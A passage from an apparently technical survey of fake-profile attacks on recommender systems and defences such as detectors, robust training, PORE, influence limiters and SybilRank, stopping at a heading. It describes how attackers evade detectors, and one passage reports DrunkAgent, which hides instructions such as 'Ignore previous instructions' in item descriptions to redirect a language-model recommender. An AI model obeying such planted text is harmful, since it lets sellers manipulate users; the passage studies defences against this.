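Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, looked for a method that needs no labelled examples, because existing detectors required a lot of training data and flagged too many real users. The best-known result is a detector based on principal component analysis, which Mehta and Nejdl (2009), in *Unsupervised strategies for shilling detection and robust collaborative filtering*, developed further. In outline, it works like this:

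1. Subtract each user's average from their ratings, divide by the spread of those ratings, and put zeros in the empty cells.
2. Compute the covariance of every pair of users by multiplying their rows entry by entry and averaging over the whole catalogue.
3. Find the first few principal components of the resulting user-by-user matrix. These are the main patterns of shared variation, and each gives every user a loading that measures how strongly the user follows the pattern.
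4. Add up the squares of each user's loadings.
5. Flag the $r$ users with the smallest sums.

Fake users have low covariance with real ones, even though the average template works by correlating with nearly everyone. The recommender computes that correlation only over films both users have rated, while the covariance here covers the whole catalogue. In MovieLens 100K, a fake user with 50 randomly chosen fillers shares only about three films with a typical real user, who has rated 106 of the 1,682 films. Even perfect agreement on three films adds little to an average over 1,682. Real users mostly rate the same popular films, so they overlap much more with one another.

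For example, suppose three real users have a covariance of 0.5 with each other and 0.05 with a fake user, and everyone's variance is 1. On the first component, the squared loadings are 0.33 for each real user and 0.007 for the fake one. However, many fake users who copy each other closely can form a strong component of their own, which gives them high loadings.

The operator also has to choose $r$. Researchers reported very good results in early tests, but they set $r$ to the true number of fake users, which an operator doesn't know. In *RecAD*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) ran the detector against five attacks, and it caught only 0% to 6% of the fake users. Their precision and recall figures imply that it flagged about 1.6% of accounts when nearly 5% were fake. This low cut-off meant it could have caught a third of the fake users at best, but that explains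 only part of the failure.

### Supervised classifiers

A supervised classifier learns from profiles already labelled real or fake. Its inputs are usually statistics such as RDMA and profile length, along with others designed for particular templates. One of these, MeanVar, excludes the items with extreme ratings and averages the squared deviations of the remaining ratings from their item means. In the example above, it is 0.90 for the real user and 0.03 for the fake one, whose filler ratings are suspiciously close to the item means.

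In 2006, Burke, Mobasher and colleagues tested three standard classifiers on average-template attacks. The support vector machine and the decision tree found nearly all the fake profiles at an attack size of 1%, but they flagged more real users than the nearest-neighbour classifier did. With the support vector machine as a filter, attacks of up to 10% no longer shifted the target's predicted rating. Removing the wrongly flagged users increased the recommender's average error by less than 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

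Supervised detectors also did better than the principal-component method in *RecAD*. Wang, Ye and colleagues tested three, which found about 63%, 85% and 91% of the fake users, with little variation between attacks. These detectors need labelled examples and may miss an attack unlike those examples.

### Groups, time windows and graphs

Fake users who look normal individually may still stand out as a group, because they all have to rate the target. UnRAP, an unsupervised method, first ranks users by how poorly their ratings fit the usual user and item averages. It treats the item on which the top ten users deviate most as the likely target. It then moves a ten-user window down the ranking until the ratings of that item stop deviating from the norm. The users up to that point are suspects, except those who haven't rated the item or whose ratings of it deviate in the opposite direction.

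The timing of ratings can also reveal fake users. Suppose an item normally gets two five-star ratings a day, and 13 fake users bring one day's total to 15. If real ratings arrive independently, the chance of getting 15 or more in a day is about four in a billion. Spread over 26 days, the same fake ratings raise the expected total only from 52 to 65, and chance alone produces at least 65 about one time in twenty. If an operator flagged every item that reached 65, about 5,000 out of 100,000 such items with no fake ratings would be false alarms.

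Real people also act in groups. In 2008, players angry about the copy protection in the video game *Spore* filled its Amazon page with complaints and bad ratings. A group detector would probably have flagged these players, although most were presumably genuine customers.

Click fraud leaves a similar pattern in the graph that links users to the products they click on. In the "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, a co-visitation attack on online shops, fake users click on popular products and a low-quality one. These accounts and products form a dense block in the graph because nearly every account has clicked on nearly every product. Lu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale Fake Click Detection for E-commerce Recommendation Systems*, built a detector for this attack and report that it found the fake clicks quickly and effectively in real e-commerce data.

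Some graph models detect fraud and predict ratings at the same time. GraphRfi (2020) uses a graph neural network, which builds each user's vector partly from the items the user has rated and the other users who rated them. A second component estimates the probability $q_u$ that user $u$ is genuine. In simplified form, the training loss is

$$\sum_{(u,i)} q_u\,(\hat r_{u,i} - r_{u,i})^2 + \lambda L_{\text{fraud}}$$

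where $\hat r_{u,i}$ is the predicted rating, $L_{\text{fraud}}$ penalizes wrong fraud labels and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two tasks. If a suspicious user with $q_u = 0.1$ gives five stars where the model predicts two, the error adds 0.9 to the loss instead of 9. The fraud component also uses each user's prediction errors as evidence, since ratings that the model can't explain may be fake. A soft weight does less harm to a wrongly suspected user than deletion would. But the fraud component needs labelled examples, and a fake user with a "genuine" label keeps most of its influence.

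### What evasion costs the attacker

Attackers can change whichever feature a detector measures. Sundar and colleagues describe several ways to do this, which they say may slightly reduce an attack's effect.

In *target shifting*, the attacker gives the target item four stars instead of five to avoid an extreme rating. In the earlier example with Ana, the five-star fake profile raised the prediction for film 6 from 2.0 to 3.2. A four-star rating would raise it only to 2.8, so the attacker loses a third of the gain.

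*Noise injection* adds random amounts to the filler ratings so that they don't match the item means too closely. This makes MeanVar look more normal but weakens the fake users' correlation with real users. If the item means have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the noise has one of 0.6, the correlation falls to 0.8 / √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 80% of its former value. Some fake users may then drop out of real users' neighbourhoods.

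Choosing *popular fillers* helps fake users evade both RDMA and the principal-component detector, because popular films have many ratings and most users have rated some of them. This does not necessarily weaken the attack, since a larger overlap with real users also helps a fake user become their neighbour. The drawback is that fake users resemble each other more when they all choose fillers from the same short list.

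A profile with *fewer fillers* stands out less for its length, but the target has more weight in its RDMA. In the example, the target adds 0.25 / 4, or 0.063, to the RDMA of a four-film profile and only 0.005 to that of a 50-film profile. A short profile also shares fewer films with each real user, so it has less influence on recommenders that discount small overlaps.

Fake profiles copied from real users are harder to detect than ones built from ordinary templates. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, made fake users by copying real profiles and adding one to three target items. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random fake user gets a higher suspicion score than a random real one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On MovieLens-1M, the AUROC of a classifier using RDMA and similar statistics fell from 0.98 against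 template profiles to 0.58 against the copies. Much of this drop is probably due to long profiles, because one or two odd ratings hardly change an average over 165 films.

The scores of detectors that used the user vectors of LightGCN, a graph-based recommender, fell from nearly 1.0 to about 0.5. LightGCN ignores the ratings' values and learns only from which items each user has rated, and a copy has rated almost the same items as the original. Swarup and colleagues prove that no detector can beat chance if fake and real profiles are exactly alike in the features it receives.

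The Jaccard index still works, because it compares the profiles directly. Scoring each user by their highest similarity to anyone else gave an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97. But average precision, which summarizes how many of the flagged users are fake at different cut-offs, was only 0.50 to 0.57. One likely reason is that the similarity between a copy and its original counts equally for both users, so the detector flags both. An attacker could lower the similarity by combining halves of two real profiles. If these had 100 films each and none in common, the fake profile's similarity to either would be about 0.33 after adding a target. Swarup and colleagues did not test this or measure how well their copies promoted the targets.

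### Most flagged accounts can be real

Suppose 1% of a service's 100,000 accounts are fake, and a detector finds 90% of the fake accounts but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones.

| | Fake | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |

About 85% of the flagged accounts are real (4,950 / 5,850). In general, if $\pi$ is the share of accounts that are fake, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flagged accounts that are fake is

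$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The best supervised detector in *RecAD* performed almost exactly like the one in the example, finding 91.0% of the fake users in one attack and wrongly flagging 5.4% of the real ones. Its published precision was 91.5%, but these figures imply that about 39% of the test accounts were fake. If only 1% were fake, its precision would be about 15%. By the same calculation, the precision of the weakest of the three detectors would fall from 72% to 4%.

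A stricter cut-off can therefore be better even if it misses more fake users. A detector with 60% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 600 fake and 99 real accounts in the example, so 86% of the flagged accounts would be fake. The operator could also use a detector that needs little computation to choose accounts for a closer check. Deleting every account it flags would harm the recommender as well as the users. One early filter increased the average prediction error by about 10% on data that contained no attack.

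### The missing ground truth

Public rating datasets don't show which users are fake. Researchers usually treat all the original users as real and the ones they add as fake, but some of the original users may also be fake. If 100 of 10,000 original users are fake, a perfect detector will appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%. The added profiles can also mislead, because they follow rules the researchers chose and real attackers may behave differently. Companies rarely publish details of the attacks they find.

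Some studies search for existing fraud. *Discovering shilling groups in a real e-commerce platform* used principal components to rank groups of users on Amazon.cn by how suspiciously they behaved, and identified shilling groups among them. Without confirmed labels, such a study can show that the groups look suspicious but can't measure how many shilling groups the method missed.

The best evidence comes from platforms that have investigated accounts themselves. *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* tested a principal-component method on Facebook accounts known to be fake, compromised or colluding. The method modelled how ordinary users like pages and flagged accounts that deviated strongly from this pattern. It detected all three kinds of account with few false positives and no labelled training examples. This supports the use of principal components on a live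 platform's data, although Mehta and Nejdl's method differs in flagging accounts with small loadings.

### Detectors and attacks since 2025

Newer attacks try to remove the regularities that detectors rely on. Qiao, Chen and Yuan (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, generate fake users with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, trained to make them both varied and realistic. Nguyen and colleagues report that AGAS weakens representative detectors. Older kinds of attack can also be hard to detect. Mao and colleagues scored profiles in an Amazon books dataset by how often pairs of items in each profile occur together, and this method detected a plain injection attack with an AUROC of only 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

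Several new detectors use language models to analyse the items' text. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first picks out suspicious users with behavioural checks that need little computation. A small language model then checks whether the items in each suspect's profile make sense together, based on their titles and descriptions. For example, a history of gardening books and one unrelated phone charger might look odd. The detector worked against six kinds of attack and against methods it had not seen in training. Real users often buy unrelated items too, so its false-positive rate matters as much as its recall.

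*GuardAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2027; released in November 2026 ahead of a conference) is designed to detect manipulated product text, rather than fake profiles, in recommenders built on language models. It learns written rules from its mistakes and uses them, with similar past examples, to judge new text. Yang and colleagues tested it on six attacks that alter item titles, for example by adding typos, swapping in synonyms or rewriting the whole title with ChatGPT. They also tested it on DrunkAgent, an attack that hides instructions to the recommender in an item's description. None of the seven attacks used fake users, so the results don't show how well GuardAgent would detect fake profiles.

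On Amazon product titles, GuardAgent caught 88% of the manipulated texts and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones. It caught 68% on Yelp and did worst on swapped words, which often look natural. It caught every DrunkAgent text without training on that attack, but the published example is easy to spot because it contains long runs of exclamation marks and the words "Ignore previous instructions". Half of the test texts were manipulated, and GuardAgent's precision on Amazon was 97%. At the same error rates, its precision would fall to about 23% if only 1% of listings were manipulated.

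## Recommendation algorithms that limit a fake user's influence

Every detector misses some fake users, so an operator may also want a recommender that learns less from those it misses. In their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues call this robust training and treat it as the main alternative to filtering out fake users. The simplest methods change how training handles errors, and the most ambitious provably limit the damage fake users can do.

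### Capping or trimming large errors

Ordinary matrix factorization minimizes squared errors, so a rating three stars away from the prediction has three times as much influence on the model as a rating one star away. This helps an attacker who gives five stars to a film most people dislike. The Huber loss squares small errors but caps the influence of any rating whose error exceeds a threshold. A trimmed loss ignores the ratings that fit the model worst.

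Suppose a film has ten real ratings (one 1, six 2s and three 3s), and five fake users then rate it. The model estimates a single number for the film. The Huber threshold is one star, and the trimmed estimate averages the ten ratings closest to one another.

| Loss | No fake ratings | Five fake 5s | Five fake 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2.20 | 3.13 | 2.47 |
| Huber | 2.22 | 2.78 | 2.50 |
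| Trimmed | 2.20 | 2.20 | 2.80 |

Trimming removes the fake 5s completely. With the Huber loss, each of them pulls with a strength of 1, however far away it is, and the estimate $m$ settles where the pulls cancel out:

$$-1 + 6(2-m) + 3(3-m) + 5 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = 2.78$$

The last column shows how this fails. A 3 is an ordinary rating for this film, and eight 3s and two 2s are closer together than the ten real ratings. Trimming therefore discards five honest ratings and keeps all the fake ones, which helps the attacker more than squared error does. A full factorization also helps the attacker because each fake user gets its own vector, which training adjusts to fit the fake ratings.

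*Recommender Systems Robust to Data Poisoning using Trim Learning* (Hidano and Kiyomoto, 2020) describes an algorithm that trims whole users and items instead of single ratings. The algorithm fits the vectors using the currently selected users and items, computes the error for every user and item, selects those with the smallest errors, and repeats until the selection stops changing. It relies on the assumption that fake users are hard to fit because attackers can't imitate real people well.

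The table shows the share of fake users that the algorithm trimmed in a test on MovieLens-1M with an attack size of 10%. The last row covers obfuscated profiles, which take their filler items from popular films and rate them around the overall mean.

| Template | Fillers 5% of films | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76% | 94% | 100% |
| Average | 76% | 94% | 100% |
| Bandwagon | 32% | 86% | 99% |
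| Obfuscated | 33% | 92% | 100% |

These results overstate how well the method would work in practice. Hidano and Kiyomoto set it to keep exactly as many users as there were real ones, and exactly as many items as the fake users had left unrated, but an operator would know neither number. For every fake user the method kept, it removed a real one, up to about 410 of the 6,040 real users in the worst case in the table. It also removed as many films as the fake users had rated, about 395 when fillers made up 10% of the catalogue. Hidano and Kiyomoto don't report how accurate the remaining recommendations were, or whether the target film still appeared in anyone's list.

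Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey describes LoRec, which gives suspicious users less weight in training, as GraphRfi does, but uses a language model to judge how suspicious each user looks. It too depends on fake users looking unusual.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training disturbs the model while it learns, so that small disturbances later don't change its recommendations. Adversarial personalized ranking (APR), from 2018, applies this to BPR. For a user $u$ who clicked on item $i$ but not on item $j$, the BPR loss is $-\ln \sigma(x_u \cdot (y_i - y_j))$, which falls as the gap between the two scores grows. APR minimizes

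$$\min_\theta \Big[ L(\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta+\delta) \Big]$$

where $\theta$ contains all the vectors, $\delta$ is the worst disturbance of size $\epsilon$ or less, and $\lambda$ sets how much the disturbed loss counts. The attack by Xie and colleagues uses the same device for the opposite purpose.

For example, take $x_u = (1.2, 0.3)$ and $y_i - y_j = (0.5, 0.2)$. The gap between the two items' scores is 0.66. The worst change of size 0.3 to the user's vector points opposite to $y_i - y_j$ and cuts the gap to about 0.50, so training keeps widening the gap. If fake users later shift the vectors a little, item $i$ should still rank above item $j$.

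A model can partly offset a disturbance of fixed size by making its vectors longer. Doubling the length of every vector in the example raises the gap to 2.64, and the same disturbance removes 12% of it instead of 24%. PamaCF (2024) sets the size for each user, giving larger disturbances to users with longer vectors.

APT (2021) disturbs the data instead of the vectors. The operator adds some fake users of its own, $D^*$, and picks their ratings to make the training loss as low as possible:

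$$\min_\theta \min_{D^*} L(D \cup D^*, \theta)$$

The added users help the model, so this isn't really a min-max problem. They reinforce the patterns that already fit the data, which gives an attacker more to outweigh.

In image recognition, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. In their original papers, however, APR, APT and PamaCF mostly improve recommendations even when nobody is attacking, probably because rating data are sparse and the disturbances make the model less likely to memorize them. A disturbance that is too large would still do harm. In the example, any disturbance above about 1.2 reverses the order of the two items, so the model would be training against the user's real preference.

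The tests of APT and PamaCF by Xie and colleagues showed that the protection is only partial. This is probably partly because APR also trains on the fake users' clicks, so it widens the gap in favour of the target item in their profiles just as it does for honest preferences. The disturbance may also be much too small to cover attacks on obscure items. The same fake ratings move an item with few real ratings much further than a popular one, so a value of $\epsilon$ that covers the popular item can be far too small for the obscure one.

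### PORE: voting among many small recommenders

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *PORE* that attackers who know defences like these can adapt to them, leading to an endless contest between attackers and defenders. They wanted a guarantee that holds for every possible set of fake ratings.

PORE, which works with any recommendation algorithm, draws a random subsample of users, trains a recommender on their ratings alone, and has it recommend one item to each of them. It repeats this many times (100,000 in most of the experiments), counting each recommendation as a vote. Each user then gets the ten items with the most votes, and a fake user can corrupt only the votes from subsamples that include it.

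With $n$ real users, $e$ fake ones and subsamples of $s$ users, the share of a real user's subsamples that contain no fake user is

$$q = \prod_{k=1}^{e} \frac{n+k-s}{n+k-1}$$

The guarantee assumes that the attacker dictates every vote in the other subsamples. Suppose that without an attack, Ana's votes all go to ten films, with 40%, 20%, 10%, 8%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 2%. To leave her with fewer than $r$ of these films, the attacker must lift $11-r$ other films above the one in place $r$, which means dividing the corrupted votes among them. So at least $r$ films are safe if

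$$v_r\, q > \frac{1-q}{11-r}$$

where $v_r$ is the original vote share of the film in place $r$. This is a simple case of the paper's main theorem. For MovieLens-100K ($n = 943$) and subsamples of 200 users, it gives:

| Fake users | Subsamples without a fake user | Films guaranteed to stay in Ana's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 5 |
| 3 | 49% | 2 |
| 5 | 31% | 1 |
| 7 | 19% | 0 |

Even if every vote went to one film, the theorem could not protect that film against more than ten fake users, an attack size of about 1.1%. Smaller subsamples would raise this limit but give each recommender less to learn from. PORE may do better in practice than the theorem guarantees, because actual fake users don't have total control over every subsample they enter. The threat model also makes the harsh assumption that each fake user can rate all 1,682 films. Jia and colleagues suggest that limiting the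 number of ratings per account would allow a stronger guarantee.

PORE lost little accuracy. Without an attack, 33.3% of the films it recommended on MovieLens-100K were among those the user had rated in the held-out data, compared with 33.1% for a single item-based recommender. On MovieLens-1M, PORE scored slightly lower than a single recommender with the item-based method (26.3% against 27.0%) and higher with BPR (36.3% against 32.4%). These tests used larger subsamples (300 users for MovieLens-100K), and at that size the maximum number of fake users in the theorem drops from ten to six. Computation is a bigger drawback than lost accuracy, and on MovieLens-10M Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 recommenders.

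PORE's guarantee doesn't cover promotion, which is the main problem for anyone worried about sellers. If nine of Ana's ten films are safe, an attacker can still put the target in the tenth place. Jia and colleagues limit their claims to attacks that degrade the service as a whole, and leave to future work a cap on how many people see a promoted item. The theorem works for any set of items, including a single one, so an operator could use it to show that a given number of fake users can't push a particular film off someone's list. But calculating any of these guarantees takes clean data, which an operator who already has fake users can't be sure of having.

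### Letting a user's own ratings expose the fakes

Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved a different kind of limit, for what they call linear algorithms. Such an algorithm learns a probability distribution over users' tastes, and the distribution it learns from two datasets together is the weighted average of those it would learn from each separately. If a share $r$ of the profiles are fake, then

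$$Q = (1-r)\,P + r\,P_{\text{fake}}$$

where $P$ is what the algorithm would have learned from honest users and $Q$ is what it learns from everyone.

The proof is short. For any sequence of ratings, $Q$ is at least $(1-r)P$, so $\ln(P/Q)$ is never more than $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$. The average of $\ln(P/Q)$ under $P$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it adds up over a user's ratings one at a time. Fake users therefore have a fixed budget of distortion for each real user, and over $n$ ratings the average is at most

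$$\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

On a rating scale from 0 to 1, this limits the typical (root-mean-square) change in a prediction to $\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}}$. With 10% fake profiles ($r = 0.1$) and 21 ratings ($n = 21$), the limit is about 0.05. A service that predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time without manipulation should then still be correct at least about 75% of the time. If half the profiles are fake, reaching the same limit takes 139 ratings.

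The user's own ratings gradually show which profiles to believe. If the fake profiles predict the user's ratings badly, each new rating reduces their weight. Neighbour methods don't necessarily learn this way. Yan and Van Roy construct a case in which half the profiles are fake, and each fake user copies an honest profile and fills in the missing ratings with the opposite of what everyone thinks. The fake profiles remain among the nearest neighbours, and the typical distortion stays at 0.24, no matter how many ratings the user gives.

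Yan and Van Roy also tested this on Netflix data, with 4,000 real users and between 444 and 4,000 fake ones who promoted half of the 500 films. The fake users' influence stayed under the theoretical limit with a linear method and a close relative, naive Bayes, but went far over it with a neighbour method. The robust methods predicted reasonably well, but Yan and Van Roy concede that the methods weren't competitive with Netflix's own algorithm.

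The guarantee treats the new user's ratings as draws from $P$, so it covers only people who behave as the honest data suggest. It is also an average over items. Suppose every honest user likes a certain film, and the 10% of profiles that are fake match the honest ones on everything else but dislike that film. Ana's first 21 ratings then fit the honest and fake profiles equally well, and her prediction for the film drops from 1 to 0.9, which uses up the whole budget on one item. Requiring users to rate 21 items before they get recommendations doesn't prevent this.

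The linear method in the Netflix test also makes unpopular items hard to discover. It treats a missing rating as equally likely to be any value, which helps keep distortion low. But on a like/dislike scale, a film that only 1% of users have rated would then get a prediction close to 0.5, even if all of those users liked it.

### Accounts that have to earn their influence

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami's influence limiter, from 2007, uses the order in which ratings arrive. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) compares it to a prediction market, in which traders profit if they move the price in the right direction. When an account rates an item, the system records how much the rating moved the prediction for a particular user, say Ana. Once Ana rates the item, the system can calculate whether the account made the prediction more or less accurate.

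Each account has a balance for Ana, equal to the net improvement it has produced so far plus a small starting allowance of $c/n$. The system limits the account's effect on the next prediction so that the damage can't exceed the balance, even in the worst case. An account can therefore never do more than $c/n$ of net damage, and $n$ accounts together can't do more than $c$, however few honest raters there are.

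Suppose $c = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, so that a new account starts with a balance of 0.001, and measure damage by the squared error. The system currently predicts a 0.5 chance that Ana will like an item, and a new account's rating would raise it to 0.9. If Ana disliked the item, the error would rise from 0.25 to 0.81, an increase of 0.56, which far exceeds the account's balance. The system therefore moves the prediction only to 0.501. If Ana likes the item, the balance roughly doubles to 0.002, and the next move can be twice as large. If every prediction starts at 0.5, the account needs eleven correct ratings in a row before it can move a prediction all the way to 0.9.

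Protecting against a million accounts instead of a thousand would take about ten more doublings, so the information lost grows with the logarithm of $n/c$. Resnick and Sami prove that the limiter discards at most on the order of $\log(n/c)$ of information from each honest rater. The loss occurs because the limiter discards useful ratings while the rater's account is still building its balance.

They also prove that no other design can avoid this loss of information. In the worst case, any equally robust recommender must discard information of the same order from every genuine rater. The proof considers attackers who rate at random. A random rater will sometimes have a run of lucky guesses, and the system needs many ratings to distinguish this luck from real knowledge, so until then it has to limit the influence of lucky and knowledgeable raters alike. A recommender that could withstand an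 unlimited number of fake accounts would therefore have to ignore its honest users completely.

The guarantee limits net damage, so a patient seller can still exploit it. The seller's accounts can rate other people's products honestly for a month, then use the credit they earn to promote the seller's own. Ana would be no worse off overall, apart from the starting allowance, but she would still be recommended the bad product. The limiter also counts only a rating's immediate effect. Resnick and Sami warn that attackers can often work out how a rating will affect later predictions, and that the guarantee doesn't cover those later effects.

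Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, addresses the same problem for reputation systems in general. He compares most of them to cryptography before it had a theory, because they use ad hoc techniques that depend on secrecy. His own system has a proven guarantee under extremely pessimistic assumptions.

### Choosing between the guarantees

| | PORE | Linear algorithms | Influence limiter |
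|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator must limit | Number of fake users | Share of profiles that are fake | Number of fake accounts |
| What is guaranteed | Some of each user's recommendations stay | Small average distortion | Small total net damage |
| Cost to new users | They wait until the operator retrains thousands of models | They need to rate 20 or so items first | Their ratings count for little at first |
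| Cost to unpopular items | Many subsamples contain none of their raters | Predictions stay near the middle of the scale | They depend on the few raters with credit |

PORE can put unpopular items at a large disadvantage. When each subsample contains 200 of 943 users, an item with three ratings is missing from about half of the subsamples, and a recommender trained without any ratings of an item usually can't vote for it.

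The influence limiter best suits a service where people rate often and keep their accounts for years, since it needs no clean data and rewards honest raters. It would do little for a shop where most customers leave one review, because hardly any account would earn a balance. PORE suits a small, valuable catalogue better, where the operator has enough computing power to run it and expects a handful of fake users at most. The linear methods are most promising when there are many fake profiles, but only for users with long histories.

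None of the three limits the hit ratio of a promoted item, which most attackers in the earlier experiments tried to raise. All three also weaken as the attacker adds accounts, so their practical value depends on how many accounts one person can open and keep.

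## Finding fake accounts from the social graph

One way to limit fake accounts is to allow each person only one account. *The Sybil Attack*, by Douceur (2002), shows how hard this is when no central authority checks identities. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers deal with one another directly. Researchers have since used "sybil" for any of the many accounts that one party secretly controls.

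Without an authority, newcomers can prove they are separate only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving several hard puzzles at the same time. An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest permitted member can still pass as 1,000 members. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer and create any number of identities.

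Having members vouch for newcomers doesn't keep out fake identities. If a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, an attacker with three accepted identities can vouch for as many more as they like. Even a weak attacker can gain extra identities if members test newcomers at different times. With 10,000 honest members and a requirement that 100 of them vouch for each newcomer, the attacker can show a different identity to each group of 100 members and end up with 100 identities.

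Ruling out sybils would therefore require participants to have nearly equal resources, all identities to be tested at the same time, and more participants to vouch for an identity than there are attackers. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large system. The operator of a recommender is a central authority and could check identities or charge for accounts, but because sign-up is free and easy, it faces much the same problem.

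### Few links to real people

An attacker can create accounts alone, but a friendship on a social network requires the other person's consent. Researchers call a link between a real account and a fake one (a sybil) an attack edge. An attacker who has fooled 50 people into one friendship each has 50 attack edges, whether the attacker runs 100 accounts or 100,000. The sybils can befriend one another freely, but only those 50 links connect them to everyone else. Detection based on the social graph requires mutual friendships, so it suits social networks better than shops, whose customers usually have no links to one another.

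Most graph methods look for this bottleneck with random walks. A random walk starts at one account and moves at each step to a randomly chosen friend. In nearly any connected network, after enough steps, the walk's chance of being at a given account no longer depends on where it started, only on how many friends that account has. The mixing time is the number of steps until this holds to a close approximation. A network of $n$ accounts is fast mixing if its mixing time grows only like $\log n$.

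A bottleneck slows mixing because a random walk takes a long time to reach the few links that cross it. If real users form a fast-mixing network, a short walk from a real account can reach almost any other real account but will rarely reach a sybil. With $g$ attack edges and $n$ real accounts, a walk of $\ell$ steps from a random real account crosses an attack edge with probability at most $g\ell/n$. For a million real accounts, 100 attack edges and 20 steps, this bound is 0.2%.

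### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) turned this into a way for one member of a peer-to-peer network to decide whether to accept another. Each account randomly pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one and keeps the pairing fixed. Two routes that enter an account over the same link therefore follow the same path from then on.

Each account follows one such route for about $\sqrt{n}\log n$ steps, or roughly 2,000 in a network of a million. One member accepts another if their routes cross. Two honest routes this long very probably cross, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small crowd often share a birthday. Sybils' routes can reach the honest region only over attack edges, and all routes that cross the same attack edge merge. The merged routes differ only in how many steps they have left, and the protocol lets only one account register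 for each number of remaining steps. Each attack edge therefore admits at most about 2,000 sybils.

*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues (2008), replaces the long route with many short ones. Each account follows about $\sqrt m$ routes of about $\log n$ steps, where $m$ is the number of links between honest accounts. Two accounts match if a route from one ends on the same link as a route from the other. Each attack edge gives the attacker about $\log n$ places to register a sybil in each round of routes, or about $\sqrt m \log n$ in total. A sybil needs about $\sqrt m$ places to have a good chance of a match, so each attack edge lets in only about $\log n$ sybils. A further rule limits how many others an account can accept through any one of its routes, in case some of those routes lead into the sybil part of the graph.

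| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Sybils accepted per attack edge | order of $\sqrt n \log n$ | order of $\log n$ |
| The same, in a synthetic network of a million | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges at which the guarantee ends | about 15,000 | about 100,000 |
| Attack edges needed for sybils to outnumber real users | about 500 | about 100,000 |

Yu and colleagues also prove that any method based on mixing time must accept at least a constant number of sybils per attack edge, so SybilLimit is within a factor of about $\log n$ of the best possible. SybilLimit's guarantee leaves out a small fraction of honest members, usually those close to attack edges.

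Both methods depend on real networks mixing fast. Yu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough for samples from Friendster, LiveJournal and a database of computer science papers to mix well, although later studies measured longer mixing times on some networks. Both methods also need links that reflect real relationships. SybilGuard was designed for links like those between colleagues or relatives, and explicitly not for those between "friends" who meet in online chat rooms.

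### SybilRank

The operator of a social network can see the whole graph, so it doesn't need a protocol between members. SybilRank, which Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012) describe in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, ranks all accounts by how likely they are to be real:

1. Staff check a few accounts by hand. The operator divides a fixed amount of "trust" among those that are real, called the seeds.
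2. At each step, every account divides all its trust equally among its friends.
3. After about $\log n$ steps, the operator stops and divides each account's trust by its number of friends.
4. Staff inspect the accounts with the lowest scores.

If $T_i(v)$ is the trust of account $v$ after $i$ steps and $\deg(u)$ is the number of friends $u$ has, the second step is

$$T_i(v) = \sum_{u \text{ is a friend of } v} \frac{T_{i-1}(u)}{\deg(u)}$$

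This calculates the probabilities of a random walk from the seeds without simulating any walks. In a made-up network, Ana, Ben, Carla and Omar are real users who are all friends with one another. Three sybils are also all friends with one another, and Omar has accepted a friend request from Sybil 1. Ana is the seed and starts with 360 units of trust.

| Account | Friends | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 2, per friend | In the long run, per friend |
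|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 360 | 0 | 110 | 36.7 | 18 |
| Ben | 3 | 0 | 120 | 70 | 23.3 | 18 |
| Carla | 3 | 0 | 120 | 70 | 23.3 | 18 |
| Omar | 4 | 0 | 120 | 80 | 20.0 | 18 |
| Sybil 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 10.0 | 18 |
| Sybil 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Sybil 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

In the second step, for example, Ben and Carla each give Ana a third of their 120 units, and Omar gives her a quarter of his, so she has 40 + 40 + 30 = 110. Every real account now scores higher than every sybil. SybilRank stops early because trust keeps leaking over the attack edge, and eventually all accounts would have the same amount per friend, as the last column shows.

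Dividing by the number of friends stops an attacker from raising sybils' scores by linking them to one another. Cao and colleagues prove that, if the real part of the network is fast mixing and the $g$ attack edges fall at random, the number of sybils that rank above real accounts is at most of order $g\log n$. The guarantee weakens as sybils befriend more real accounts. In a simulation with 10,000 real Facebook accounts and 5,000 sybils, a random real account ranked above a random sybil only 70% of the time once there were 1,500 attack edges.

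### The deployment at Tuenti

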